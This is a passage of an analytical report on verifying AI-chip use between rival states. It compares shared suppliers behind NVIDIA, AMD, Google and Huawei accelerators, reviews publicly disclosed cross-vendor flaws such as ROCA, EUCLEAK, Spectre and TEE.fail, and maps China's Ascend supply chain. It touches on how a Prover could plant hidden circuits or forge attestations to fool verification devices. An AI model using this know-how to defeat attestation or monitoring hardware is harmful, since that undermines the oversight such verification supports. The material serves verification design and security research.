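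Nvidia and AMD also buy design software from the same few firms. Synopsys and Cadence competed for the combined company's contract when AMD bought Xilinx. TSMC limits the choice further, because foundries specify which tools their customers must use for the final checks. According to ABI Research, TSMC expanded its partnerships with Cadence, Siemens and Synopsys in September 2025 to certify its latest design workflows. Nvidia's Blackwell and AMD's MI350 were therefore almost certainly checked with some of the same software.

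ABI Research reports that NVIDIA invested $2 billion in Synopsys, one of these suppliers, in December 2025. NVIDIA therefore owns part of a company on which its rival may depend. The investment is far too small to give NVIDIA control of a company that had just spent $35 billion on an acquisition, and it gives no reason to suspect the tools.

Neither NVIDIA nor AMD publishes a full list of the licensed blocks it uses, so an outsider can't complete that part of the inventory. One visible difference is that NVIDIA sells most Blackwells in systems with its own Grace processor, which contains Arm cores, while AMD makes server processors with a different instruction set.

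NVIDIA and AMD each develop their own AI computing cores, their own drivers and much of their own firmware. This is the best reason to treat their chips as different designs, and it should give real protection against a mistake by an engineer at either company. It gives much less protection against a fault from TSMC or the design tools.

Replacing the AMD chip with Google's TPU would still leave shared suppliers. Epoch AI explains that Google designs the overall architecture, while Broadcom does the physical design and places the orders with TSMC. The latest TPU also uses TSMC's 3-nanometre process, so in that respect it is closer to the MI350 than Blackwell is. OpenAI's new chip would add another brand to the comparison, but Broadcom is also a supplier for that chip.

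In Voronoi's data, two units of computing power picked at random have different designers about 52% of the time. But NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon account for 97% of the total and all use TSMC, so both units come from TSMC about 94% of the time. The effective number of suppliers falls from 2.1 when counted by designer to less than 1.1 when counted by foundry, even if TSMC made none of Huawei's chips.

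Counting countries gives almost the same result because the same four companies are all American. High-bandwidth memory has two South Korean makers and one American one, so counting by country lowers the effective number from 2.6 to 1.4. China would have particular reason to count this way as Verifier, since the American government could give several American companies the same order.

### Which shared suppliers could pass on a flaw

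Sharing a supplier can make a comparison between two devices less reliable if the supplier's product affects what the finished devices do. If the product affects only whether the devices can be made, the shared supplier puts their supply at risk instead.

**Licensed cores** and **firmware** are the clearest cases, because both devices contain copies of the same design or code. Kundojjala and colleagues describe how a core vendor designs a block once and licenses it repeatedly. A flaw in the block can therefore appear in every chip that includes it. A faulty video decoder would hardly matter in an auditing computer, but a faulty core that guards signing keys could be disastrous. Firmware is somewhat less dangerous, only because it is easier to repair.

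**Design tools** pass on flaws less directly. Two companies that use the same synthesis tool give it different code, so a bug in the tool might corrupt one chip and leave the other intact. An attacker could be more selective and make the tool add a hidden circuit whenever it detects a particular kind of block. Companies' design tests would almost certainly miss a trigger like the 128-bit number in the earlier example, even though they are thorough. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that checking takes 60–70% of design time, with simulators running billions of test inputs. The later comparison of layout and circuit wouldn't help either if the hidden circuit were already in the version used as the reference.

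A **foundry** can pass on a flaw in two ways. It supplies standard cells, the small pre-designed circuits from which the synthesis tool builds a chip. A weakness in one of these cells would affect many designs on the same process, though Blackwell and the MI350 are less likely to share one because they use different processes. The foundry also receives the complete layout of every chip it makes and could alter it before manufacture.

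A deliberate change to one AI accelerator is a greater concern than an accidental flaw in a manufacturing process. AI accelerators used only about 12% of the most advanced wafers in 2025, so an accidental flaw would have a good chance of appearing first in phones or computers, where many other customers would notice it. A deliberate change would not appear in those products, so those customers could not catch it.

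Memory and packaging fall in between. Faulty memory can corrupt data, but this would usually spoil a result, and producing a believable false one is much harder. However, memory is becoming more complicated. HBM4, the newest generation, contains logic chips, and all the data that a model stores in that memory passes through them. Counterpoint Research reports demand for these chips at Samsung's foundry. A packaging plant could in principle add an unauthorised part, though inspectors could take a package apart to look for one.

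ASML's monopoly on **lithography machines** mainly threatens supply. A machine prints the pattern the foundry gives it and needs no information about what the circuit does. Bad printing would usually produce defective chips that fail their factory tests. Adding a working backdoor through the machine would require precise changes to a pattern someone else designed, and there are much easier places to attack. The monopoly is therefore compatible with design diversity, even though lithography has the lowest effective number in the table.

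The more suppliers two accelerators share, the more likely the Prover is to know a weakness that affects both. Suppose they share five suppliers that could pass on a flaw, and the Prover has a 1% chance of knowing a usable weakness through each. If these chances are independent, the probability that it knows at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. The percentages are invented, but the result is close to the 5% that outweighed the benefit of a second device in the earlier calculation. An American Prover might have a better chance with Synopsys, Cadence and Broadcom than with foreign suppliers, because all three are under its jurisdiction.

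Concentration does have one advantage for verification. MIRI recommends tracking chips partly because their "highly bottlenecked" supply chain is easier to secure, and inspectors who supervised TSMC's production could cover nearly every leading accelerator. Harack and colleagues likewise say that growing differences between companies' hardware make verification harder, since each added device can bring new weaknesses. But if the inspectors missed a problem at TSMC, they would miss it in every brand made there.

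Even if a shared supplier can't introduce a flaw into rival brands' chips, it may delay the replacement of a flawed chip. If researchers found an unfixable weakness in NVIDIA's Blackwell, the parties might agree to replace it with AMD's MI350. AMD would then need far more memory and packaging capacity, but NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon were using over 90% of both in 2025. Unless NVIDIA gave up its share, the replacement would have to wait for new production lines.

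## Have hardware flaws spread across rival vendors?

Security researchers have repeatedly found the same flaw in products from several competing companies. Sometimes the companies had bought the same part or copied the same code, which an inventory of suppliers would show. In other cases they had separately made the same design decision, which an inventory would miss. But many serious flaws have affected only one maker's products, as a Verifier hopes when buying from two makers.

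### One library inside many brands

Infineon, a German chipmaker, sells secure elements and trusted platform modules that other companies build into their own products. The chips come with Infineon's cryptographic library. In January 2017, researchers found that this library generated weak keys for RSA, a common method of encrypting and signing. An RSA key depends on two large prime numbers that nobody should be able to guess, but the library always chose primes with a particular structure (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017, *ROCA*). Anyone who had a device's public key could therefore calculate its private key without touching the device. The calculation cost at most $76 for a 1,024-bit key and about $40,000 for a 2,048-bit one.

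Infineon had been making vulnerable chips since at least 2012, and some had passed demanding security certifications. The chips were in identity documents, login tokens and computers. Nemec and colleagues confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys and thought the true number might be a hundred or a thousand times higher. Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu released updates or guidance. Owners of devices without an update could replace them, import a key made elsewhere or switch to elliptic-curve cryptography, which the flaw didn't affect.

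In 2024 Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a French security laboratory, published EUCLEAK, a flaw in the same library's elliptic-curve signatures. The time taken by one step of the calculation depended on secret numbers, so someone with the chip in hand could recover its signing key. NinjaLab reports that the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 certification evaluations at the highest level. As far as NinjaLab knows, the flaw affects every Infineon security chip that runs the library, including trusted platform modules. It also affects older versions of the YubiKey 5, a widely used login token from another company, Yubico. Owners who followed the 2017 advice may therefore have replaced one flaw with another in the same library.

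EUCLEAK is harder to exploit than the RSA flaw because it requires physical access to the chip and, according to Candid.Technology's *Yubikey security keys found vulnerable to side-channel attacks*, equipment that cost Roche €11,000. These requirements are much less reassuring for a Verifier whose device sits in the Prover's data centre than for someone who keeps a login token in a pocket.

Infineon wrote a patch, and Yubico replaced Infineon's library with its own in May 2024. But owners can't update the firmware on a YubiKey they already have, so the change protects only new ones.

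Whether a product had the EUCLEAK flaw depended more on who wrote its code than on who made its chip. Roche studied the flaw on an older card from Feitian, a Chinese maker of tokens and smartcards. That card used Infineon's chip and library. Feitian's current products with Infineon chips run Feitian's own library, and NinjaLab believes they are safe from EUCLEAK.

But writing separate code doesn't always help. Roche recalls in *EUCLEAK* that in 2021 NinjaLab reported a similar leak in the library of NXP, one of Infineon's main rivals. That flaw exposed the signing key of a Google login token. The two companies apparently made similar mistakes in the same difficult calculation, much as Knight and Leveson's students did.

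### Copied code and shared firmware

Rival makers can also share flaws because they start from the same code. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, publishes the specification for trusted platform modules together with reference code, and many makers build their firmware from that code. In February 2023, CERT/CC's *TCG TPM2.0 implementations vulnerable to memory corruption* reported two flaws in it. Both were mistakes in checking the length of a command, and they could make a module read or overwrite two bytes of memory beyond the command's end, which might expose or corrupt its keys.

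Quarkslab, the French security company that found the flaws, confirmed them in a hardware module from Nuvoton and in every virtual module it tested, including Microsoft's and VMware's. Virtual modules are programs that do the same job for virtual machines. The flaws sometimes passed from one company's code to another's. Google, for example, built its cloud modules around IBM's version of the code, which IBM had extracted automatically from the specification.

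The Trusted Computing Group released the specification in October 2014 and the latest faulty version in November 2019. The flaws were therefore in publicly readable code for between three and eight years before their disclosure. Software and firmware updates can repair them, although CERT/CC warned that some modules might need a factory reset. In a verification scheme, a reset could mean issuing new keys to every affected device.

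The same mistake was more dangerous in some products than in others, because Microsoft, VMware and the open-source developers had each arranged the memory around the command differently. The two stray bytes might damage something important in one product and nothing in another. Microsoft rated the risk to its cloud as low. Separate engineering can therefore still give some protection after a flaw has spread, because an attack that works on one product may need changes to work on another, or may not work there at all.

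Servers share firmware more directly. NVIDIA, AMD, Huawei and Inspur have all used MegaRAC, AMI's software for server management controllers, according to the firmware security company Eclypsium. In December 2022 and January 2023, Eclypsium disclosed five flaws in MegaRAC, some of which let an attacker run unauthorised code. An American server and a Chinese one could therefore have had the same flaw in their management controllers.

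In March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed another MegaRAC flaw. A faulty login check let attackers take full control of the management controller without a password. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* reports that in June the American cybersecurity agency, CISA, added the flaw to its catalogue of those that attackers are known to have used. It was the first management controller flaw in the catalogue. Eclypsium does not say when the faulty code was introduced, but it had reported a similar login problem in the same software two years earlier.

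Each server maker had to release its own update. According to Network World, Hewlett Packard Enterprise did so on 20 March, while Lenovo appears to have taken until 17 April. Dell said its servers were safe because they use its own controller software. Dell had been on Eclypsium's earlier list of MegaRAC users, so the fact that a brand is on such a list doesn't prove that all its servers have the same flaw.

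### The same idea in different designs

In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in how processors run instructions early to save time. A fast processor guesses which instructions will come next, carries them out and discards the results if the guess was wrong. The discarded work leaves traces in the cache, a small, fast memory inside the processor, and these traces can reveal secret data.

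Spectre affected processors from Intel, AMD and Arm, although the three companies had developed their designs separately. All three designs guess which instructions will come next, because this makes processors much faster. The technique had been common since the mid-1990s, but the weakness went unpublished for about two decades. Changes to software and processor firmware block many forms of Spectre but slow processors somewhat. Removing the weakness completely would mean redesigning how processors guess or stopping them from guessing.

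*Characterizing the Variance Envelope* (2026) ran one form of Spectre on an Intel, an Arm and an AMD processor to test whether software could detect it from unusual cache activity. With no attack under way, a median of 92% of the measured cache requests missed on the AMD processor, compared with 69% on the Intel one, so a detector tuned to the Intel processor would fail on the AMD one. Processors from all three makers had the same weakness, but each needed its own detection method.

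Meltdown, which became public on the same day as Spectre, depended on a narrower design choice. Most Intel processors let instructions running ahead use data before confirming that the program had permission to read it. AMD's processors didn't, so they weren't vulnerable, while a few Arm cores and some IBM processors were. Operating system updates fixed Meltdown on existing machines but slowed some tasks. A Verifier who compared an Intel computer with an AMD one would always have had one machine safe from Meltdown but none safe from Spectre.

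In *Systematic Assessment of Cache Timing Vulnerabilities on RISC-V Processors*, Austa, Mühlberg and Dricot (2025) measured how far weaknesses of this general kind overlap. They tested three cores that use RISC-V, an open instruction set that any company may build on. One came from T-Head, a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, and two from the American company SiFive. The test covered 88 ways that the time taken to access data in the cache can reveal what another program is doing.

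The Chinese T-Head core had 70 of the 88 weaknesses, and the two American SiFive cores had 64 and 77. If the weaknesses occurred independently in each core, about 45 would appear in all three and fewer than one would be absent from all three. In fact, 6 were absent from all three and 58 appeared in all three, so 83% of the T-Head core's weaknesses were also in both SiFive cores.

There are reasons to be cautious about that percentage. Austa and colleagues adapted a test written for Intel processors, so their list favours weaknesses that come from caches in general. The two SiFive cores also resemble each other, and a measurable timing difference is not yet a practical attack. Still, the overlap is much greater than one would expect from the number of parts the cores share.

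### A shared assumption about the building

Intel and AMD made similar choices about encrypting memory. On their server processors, Confidential Computing encrypts a program's data in main memory, where the machine's operator could otherwise read it. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces two attacks disclosed in 2025 to the same root cause: encrypting the same data at the same memory address with the same key always produces the same encrypted text.

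Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) showed in *TEE.fail* that a hobbyist could exploit this with equipment costing less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for a similar set-up. They extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines and could then forge attestations. They also recovered signing keys from inside a protected program on AMD's newest server processors.

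An earlier Intel design for personal computers resisted this type of attack by varying the encryption every time it wrote data. For servers, Intel chose to give up that protection so that it could raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to one terabyte. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected processors, which together with those in earlier attacks cover every generation of its main server line since 2021. Neither Intel nor AMD promises that its products will prevent attacks that need physical access, because both expect the data centre's operator to guard the machines.

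That expectation is sensible for a bank that rents computers from a cloud company, but in the verification example the operator is the Prover. Two competing companies had designed their products for the same customers, so both left out protection against the same opponent. Buying one machine from each would not have helped the Verifier.

The attack also affected NVIDIA, even though it didn't exploit a flaw in NVIDIA's chips. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from one computer as if it came from another, which let them pass NVIDIA's check while running AI programs without any protection. The system they attacked relied on the Intel processor to attest to the rest of the machine, so the Intel and NVIDIA attestations were not independent evidence.

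Nobody can repair the processors already in use. Chuang and colleagues report Intel's view that a firmware update can't change the part that encrypts memory. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer who works with these systems, says that AMD plans no firmware update either and that the weakness will last as long as the hardware. The remaining defence is to control who can reach the machines. The post argues that an attack inside a large cloud company's data centre would involve several people and be hard to keep secret. Such an attack would be easier for a government that controls the guards, unless the Verifier's inspectors were also there.

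### Flaws that stayed with one maker

In 2024, researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany found a flaw called GhostWrite in T-Head's C910, one of the three cores that Austa and colleagues later tested. The flaw let some instructions bypass the boundaries between programs' memory. Michely (2024) reports in *GhostWrite vulnerability breaks integrity of T-Head RISC-V CPU* that an attacker could read and change anything in the machine's memory.

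Vumetric's *Faulty instructions in Alibaba's T-Head C910 RISC-V CPUs blow away all security* (2024) attributes the GhostWrite flaw to T-Head's non-standard version of the vector extension, a set of instructions for handling many numbers at once. The flaw was not in RISC-V itself, and other companies' chips didn't have it. T-Head had announced the core in 2019, so the flaw lasted about five years. The only remedy is to switch off the vector extension. According to Tom's Hardware's *GhostWrite vulnerability exploits architectural bug in RISC-V CPU to gain root access*, this disables about half of the processor's instructions and increased running time by up to 77% in tests.

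Pairing a SiFive core with a T-Head core would therefore have protected well against GhostWrite but poorly against most of the cache weaknesses.

Intel's and AMD's security features have also failed separately. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk lists Downfall, a 2023 flaw in Intel's processors, and TDXdown, which hit another Intel feature in 2024. AMD had CacheWarp in 2023 and a faulty check on processor updates in 2025. In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* showed that software alone could extract the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processor derives its attestation keys. The causes were a flaw in how the processor decrypts firmware and weak access controls on the component that stores the secret. Milan had been on sale for about five years by then. Because the secret is set in the hardware, an update can't replace one that has leaked.

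None of these five flaws is known to affect the other company's products. Each time, a Verifier who required attestations from both an Intel and an AMD machine would still have had one sound signature, as long as the other machine had no open flaw of its own. This is good evidence for buying from two makers. But a Prover could still defeat both machines by using a separate flaw in each, and researchers break such features nearly every year. The earlier calculations gave the Prover a 20% chance of defeating each device, which therefore looks too low.

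The table compares the main cases. Vendors could usually fix flaws in shared code, at least in new devices, but flaws in shared design decisions left owners with a partial fix or none.

| Flaw and year of disclosure | What the makers shared | Products affected | Time before disclosure | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA keys (ROCA), 2017 | Infineon's library | Smartcards, tokens and computers from several brands | At least 5 years | Update, new key or replacement |
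| Signatures (EUCLEAK), 2024 | Infineon's library | Infineon security chips, YubiKey 5, older Feitian cards | 14 years | New library, but not for existing YubiKeys |
| TPM 2.0, 2023 | Reference code | Microsoft, VMware, Nuvoton and others | 3 to 8 years | Update |
| AMI login check, 2025 | Management firmware | Servers from several brands | Unknown | Update from each server maker |
| Spectre, 2018 | Design principle | Intel, AMD and Arm | About 20 years | Partial |
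| Memory encryption, 2025 | Design choice and trust in the operator | Intel and AMD, with effects on NVIDIA attestation | About 4 years on Intel servers | None for existing processors |
| Meltdown, 2018 | A narrower design choice | Mostly Intel | About 20 years | Operating system update |
| GhostWrite, 2024 | Nothing | T-Head | About 5 years | Switching off the vector extension |

### Estimating β from known flaws

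*Beyond Smart Homes* (Rezaei, Bayhan and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,696 published flaws in internet-connected devices such as cameras, industrial controllers and car electronics. Only 550 of them, or 3.7%, affected more than one vendor, and 93 affected three or more. A list of famous cases can't show how common shared flaws are, because it leaves out thousands of ordinary flaws.

For comparison with β, it is better to count a flaw once for each vendor it affects, so a flaw that affects four vendors counts four times. Counted this way, about 8% of vendors' flaws also affected at least one other vendor. The figure for two particular vendors would usually be much lower, since the data include nearly 2,000 vendors. Taken at face value, this suggests that two randomly chosen vendors share very few flaws.

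But the count probably misses many shared flaws. The public database it draws on may list only the company that made a faulty part, not every company that used it. For example, a flaw in a Qualcomm chip can be listed only under Qualcomm even if many brands of phone use the chip. The count also covers all kinds of device, whereas a Verifier would compare two devices that do the same job, which are more likely to contain the same parts.

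This 8% is far below the 83% from the RISC-V cores, but the two studies counted different things. Rezaei and colleagues counted individual mistakes in particular products, and most mistakes happen only once. Austa and colleagues counted general weaknesses that follow from having a cache at all. No single β for a pair of devices covers both kinds of flaw, so anyone estimating β has to specify which kind they mean.

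Uneven testing distorts the numbers further. Researchers concentrate on widely used products, and Austa and colleagues note that RISC-V has received much less attention than Intel, AMD and Arm processors. If nobody has tested an obscure chip for a flaw already known in a popular one, the two will look independent. Quarkslab couldn't assess most hardware trusted platform modules because it couldn't observe their firmware running, and the few firmware updates it tried to analyse were encrypted. Many more modules may be affected than have been confirmed.

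Shared flaws are also sometimes found by chance. SecurityWeek reports that Eclypsium began studying AMI's firmware only after it came across leaked data that seemed to come from AMI. Without the leak, the flaws, which were shared by servers from a dozen brands, might have remained unknown.

Some methods of finding hardware flaws miss any flaw that all the tested processors share. *GhostWrite Vulnerability in C910 and C920 RISC-V CPUs* (2024) reports that CISPA researchers used differential fuzzing, which runs the same unusual instructions on several processors and looks for different results. The fuzzing detected GhostWrite because the other processors behaved correctly. If all of them had contained the same fault, their results would have matched and the fuzzing would have missed it.

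There is also a bias in the other direction. A flaw in many brands is a more important discovery than a flaw in one, so researchers have more reason to pursue it and journalists to report it. It is hard to say which bias is larger. Researchers could get a better estimate by testing a random sample of one device's flaws on the other device, whether or not they expected to find them there.

The known cases are therefore compatible with the 1% to 10% range that engineers use for sensors, but they don't confirm it. They are more useful for deciding when not to use such a range. If two devices run the same security library, β for a flaw in that library is close to 1, and the Verifier should treat them as one device for such flaws. The same applies to two servers with the same management firmware, or to two processors whose makers both assumed the operator was honest.

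They are even less useful for estimating s, the probability that the Prover knows a weakness common to both devices, because a flaw that a government finds and keeps secret doesn't appear in any database. The cases do show that a government could have kept such a flaw secret for a long time. Infineon's library contained two serious unpublished flaws from at least 2012 until 2017, and either could have worked against several brands at once. All the flaws described here appear to be accidental, so they provide no direct evidence of how often a deliberate backdoor reaches rival products.

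Rezaei and colleagues did find one pattern that matters for combining different kinds of verification device. They scored pairs of products on how far their types of mistake overlapped, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical proportions. Different kinds of product from the same vendor had a median score of 0.17, while the same kind of product from different vendors scored 0.10. Unrelated products scored close to zero. The scores are low and the difference is modest, but it suggests that a network tap and a power meter from one company may have more similar flaws than their different functions would lead one to expect.

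Low overlap in flaws is better for catching false results than for keeping secrets. The post on physical integrity points out that when several operators run the same work, one honest operator is enough to expose a false result, but any of them can leak a secret they all hold. The same is true of devices. If China's model weights pass through both an American and a Chinese auditing computer, a flaw in either could reveal them, and a thief has more flaws to choose from if the two designs have none in common.

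## How separate is China's AI hardware from America's?

Flaws have spread between rival vendors through purchased parts, copied code and common design ideas. An American and a Chinese accelerator could share all three, so coming from rival countries doesn't make them independent. Judging how independent they are requires comparing them layer by layer, from the chip's architecture through its manufacture to the software that runs on it. In each layer, the two countries may use the same supplier, or they may use different suppliers whose products share an ancestor, such as an earlier design, an instruction set or a body of code. Or the layer may be separate, with no supplier or known ancestor in common.

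Huawei's Ascend is the main test case because Epoch AI reports that Huawei has the largest share of China's market among Chinese AI chip designers. Huawei has changed the Ascend's suppliers several times since 2019, so two Ascend chips, even of the same model, can have quite different origins.

### The Ascend's architecture

In January 2016, He Tingbo, a senior Huawei chip executive, asked NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for a licence to NVIDIA's phone technology, according to *华为AI芯片来时的路*, in which the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 summarises a 2026 book about Huawei's Ascend chip. Huang refused, and the following year Huawei decided to develop its own AI chip.

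HiSilicon, Huawei's chip subsidiary, designed the DaVinci architecture for Huawei's Ascend chips. According to TechInsights, the first Ascend 910 had 32 DaVinci cores, each with 4,096 units for multiplying and adding numbers. In the current Ascend 950, each core that multiplies matrices works with two others that process lists of numbers. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) mapped this grouping by timing how much the cores slowed one another down. NVIDIA instead places its matrix units inside cores that are more general-purpose, and nothing suggests that Huawei copied NVIDIA's circuits.

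Chinese and American AI chips have more design ideas in common than circuits. Huawei's earlier Ascend chips applied one instruction to a whole block of numbers at a time. The Ascend 950 can also run many small threads side by side, which is the model behind CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system. Epoch AI notes that Huawei gave up chip area to support this even while making the chip smaller. Alongside its own HiF8 format, Huawei also lists support for MXFP8 and MXFP4, compact number formats that a group including NVIDIA, AMD and Microsoft published in 2023.

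One part of the 950's design does come from abroad. Shan and Patel found that its small built-in control processors use AArch64, the 64-bit instruction set from the British company Arm, which NVIDIA's Grace processor also uses. Huawei appears to have designed the cores itself, so Huawei and NVIDIA share a specification and its known pitfalls but probably no circuits.

### TSMC's dies and Korean memory

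TSMC manufactured Huawei's original Ascend 910. American restrictions cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, and Huawei turned to SMIC. But Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that teardowns of several Ascend 910Cs, Huawei's leading accelerators at the time, found processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) from TSMC. The samples also contained components from Samsung and SK Hynix, as well as older-generation high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

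SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that Huawei obtained 2.9 million dies from TSMC, enough for 800,000 single-die 910B chips and 1.05 million two-die 910C chips. TrendForce reports that sources told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that the figure was over 2 million. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers from TSMC in 2024 through a Chinese company, Sophgo, which has denied doing business with Huawei.

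Epoch AI estimates that Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the last months of 2024, before American export controls on it took effect. Epoch assumes that 80% of the stacks went to Huawei.

A 910C with TSMC dies and Samsung memory is much less independent of American hardware than it appears. It has the same foundry as NVIDIA's Blackwell and shares a memory supplier with AMD's MI350. Some 910Cs probably contain SMIC dies instead, and an inspector would have to open the package to find out which foundry made a particular chip.

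### What Huawei uses in 2026

Huawei's main chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same processor dies. The 950PR is for the early stage of answering a prompt, which needs a lot of computing but less memory speed. The 950DT has faster memory and suits a wider range of work. Epoch AI reports that SMIC makes the dies on its N+3 process.

A Huawei phone chip made with this process is physical evidence that it works. *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* (James, 2026) describes SemiAnalysis's teardown of the chip. Its finest wires were 32.5 nanometres apart, closer than in Intel's most advanced process, although SMIC fitted 38% fewer transistors into the same area.

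Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascends in 2026:

| Model | Units in 2026 | Processor dies | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | SMIC | Slower memory, probably from China's CXMT |
| 910C | 430,000 | TSMC stockpile, and probably some from SMIC | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and smuggled HBM |
| 950DT | 240,000 | SMIC | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC |
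| 950DT | 80,000 | SMIC | Smuggled HBM |

On these numbers, about 71% of the year's Ascend chips have a new SMIC die and about 34% contain foreign memory. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative. It infers them from unusual jumps in two Samsung distributors' revenue.

Epoch AI's estimate that 240,000 chips use Chinese HBM is also doubtful. DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* reported in October 2025 that CXMT had sent Huawei samples. In 2026, an industry source in Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* thought mass production was unlikely before the end of the year. Solca's *China's CXMT makes important brakthrough to produce HBM3E memory chips* (2026) reported progress on a newer type in August. But Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026) said on 25 November that no Chinese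 maker yet had HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source. If the 240,000 chips contain foreign memory instead, the foreign share rises from 34% to 50%.

Analysts disagree about what kind of memory the 950PR contains. Huawei calls it HBM, and so do Shan and Patel, whose test machine listed 128 gigabytes of it. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to the memory in phones, because it has half the 910C's bandwidth and because a purported photograph shows the modules too far from the processor for HBM. The label on the test machine is weak evidence, since Huawei's software may use the same label for every Ascend. A published teardown of the memory would settle the question.

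The Japanese technology site すまほん!! reports in *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026) that Huawei will present its own design for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at a conference in February 2027. Huawei would still need someone to manufacture it. In the meantime, the cost of foreign memory affects the price of Chinese accelerators. The Russian technology site CNews (2026) reports that Chinese makers raised the prices of new AI chips by up to 50% in two months as memory from global suppliers became more expensive.

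The chips already in data centres are older than the ones now in production. The Decoder, citing SemiAnalysis, reports shipments of 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and a projected 805,000 in 2025, mostly built from the TSMC stockpile. If Epoch AI's figures for 2026 are right, the 950 accounts for only about 38% of the Ascends produced from 2024 to 2026. An inspector visiting a Chinese cluster in 2027 could therefore easily find it full of chips made by TSMC.

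### Packaging and manufacturing machines

China is less dependent on foreign companies for packaging. Epoch AI names JCET, Tongfu and Huatian as Chinese firms with decades of packaging experience. As far as anyone has reported, Huawei doesn't use TSMC's CoWoS packaging for its current chips, so Huawei's packaging supply is probably separate from NVIDIA's.

China's chip factories still depend on foreign machines. SMIC can't buy the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC uses, so it prints the finest layers in several passes with an older type. Most of its best older machines still come from ASML. SemiAnalysis reported in April 2025 that SMIC and CXMT had received tens of billions of dollars' worth of tools and were still importing chemicals and materials that only one foreign company could supply.

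Epoch AI does not expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. The Decoder reports that Huawei has started a toolmaker, SiCarrier, and is expanding its own factories. Tom's Hardware describes several Chinese companies developing equipment for assembling HBM.

For now, China's purchases from abroad are growing in at least one area, machines for bonding stacked processor dies. Huawei plans to stack dies in its Ascend chips from 2030. Most of the bonding machines come from Europe and Japan and are not under export controls. The Dutch company Besi made about 27% of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% by the fourth quarter. A Chinese company, Naura, unveiled a competing machine in March 2026.

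As with ASML's sales to TSMC, these shared machines threaten supply more than they threaten independence.

### Design software

Design software could pass on a flaw, but much less is known about it. 华尔街见闻's article says that American restrictions in 2019 and 2020 limited Huawei's access to design tools as well as to TSMC, and that Huawei designed and mass-produced 381 chips between 2020 and 2026. Huawei must therefore have working design tools, but we can't tell from the number of chips who wrote them.

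In 2023 Huawei announced that it and Chinese partners had developed design tools for chips at 14 nanometres and above. The Ascend 950 needs tools for a much finer process. Huawei may have extended the Chinese tools, kept using older copies of American software, or combined the two. Epoch AI lists design tools among the areas that still need significant advances before Huawei can reach its 2031 goals for stacked chips.

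Other Chinese designers have had easier access to American tools. In May 2025 the United States told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens to stop selling to China without a licence, but lifted the restriction in July. An accelerator from Alibaba or Cambricon may therefore have gone through the same synthesis and checking software as one from NVIDIA, even if an Ascend didn't.

### AI software

Huawei first released CANN, its counterpart to NVIDIA's CUDA, in 2018. CANN includes the compiler, the libraries and the code that controls the chip, and Huawei wrote most of it separately from NVIDIA's software. But CANN's compiler builds on LLVM, an open-source project that began at the University of Illinois and that NVIDIA's compiler also uses. A mistake in the LLVM code that both compilers use could in principle affect programs on both companies' chips.

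The software layers above CANN are more similar to their American counterparts. Epoch AI reports that Huawei is making the Ascend work with PyTorch, Triton and vLLM, American open-source tools for building and running AI models. In September 2026 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its libraries, according to Shan and Patel. Some of those libraries, including DeepGEMM and FlashMLA, were first written for NVIDIA chips. The Ascend versions use different low-level instructions but can keep the original algorithm, including any mistakes in it.

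Chinese chipmakers have a commercial reason to make their chips work like NVIDIA's, since customers can switch more easily to a chip that behaves like the one they already know. Wccftech reports that Chinese cloud companies have preferred NVIDIA partly because of CUDA, its programming platform, and that a newer version of CANN, Huawei's counterpart, offers a CUDA-like way of programming.

Opinions differ on how good Huawei's software is. Epoch AI considers it years behind CUDA and reports that DeepSeek went back to NVIDIA after failing to complete a training run on Ascends, even with Huawei's engineers on site. Shan and Patel describe the Ascend ecosystem as mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028. The disagreement may come partly from timing, because the software is changing quickly. Chow and Chen, at the South China Morning Post, report that Huawei adapted its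 950 chips to DeepSeek's V4 model within hours of the model's release in 2026.

### Chinese processors and their ancestors

An accelerator needs an ordinary processor to start it, feed it data and often to vouch for the rest of the machine. In Huawei's Atlas 950 system, sixteen processors that Huawei calls "950 CPU" serve 64 Ascends. They are almost certainly from its Kunpeng line. An auditing computer or a network tap from China could contain any of the country's main processor families:

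| Processor | Instruction set | Origin of the design | Closest relative outside China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kunpeng (Huawei) | Arm | Huawei's own cores | Arm-based processors from NVIDIA and Amazon |
| Phytium | Arm | Its own cores, with military university roots | The same |
| Hygon | x86 | AMD's first Zen generation | AMD's EPYC |
| Zhaoxin | x86 | VIA of Taiwan, whose design team was in Texas | VIA's older processors |
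| Loongson | LoongArch | Chinese Academy of Sciences | MIPS, its former instruction set |
| T-Head and XiangShan | RISC-V | Alibaba and the Chinese Academy of Sciences | SiFive and other RISC-V designs |

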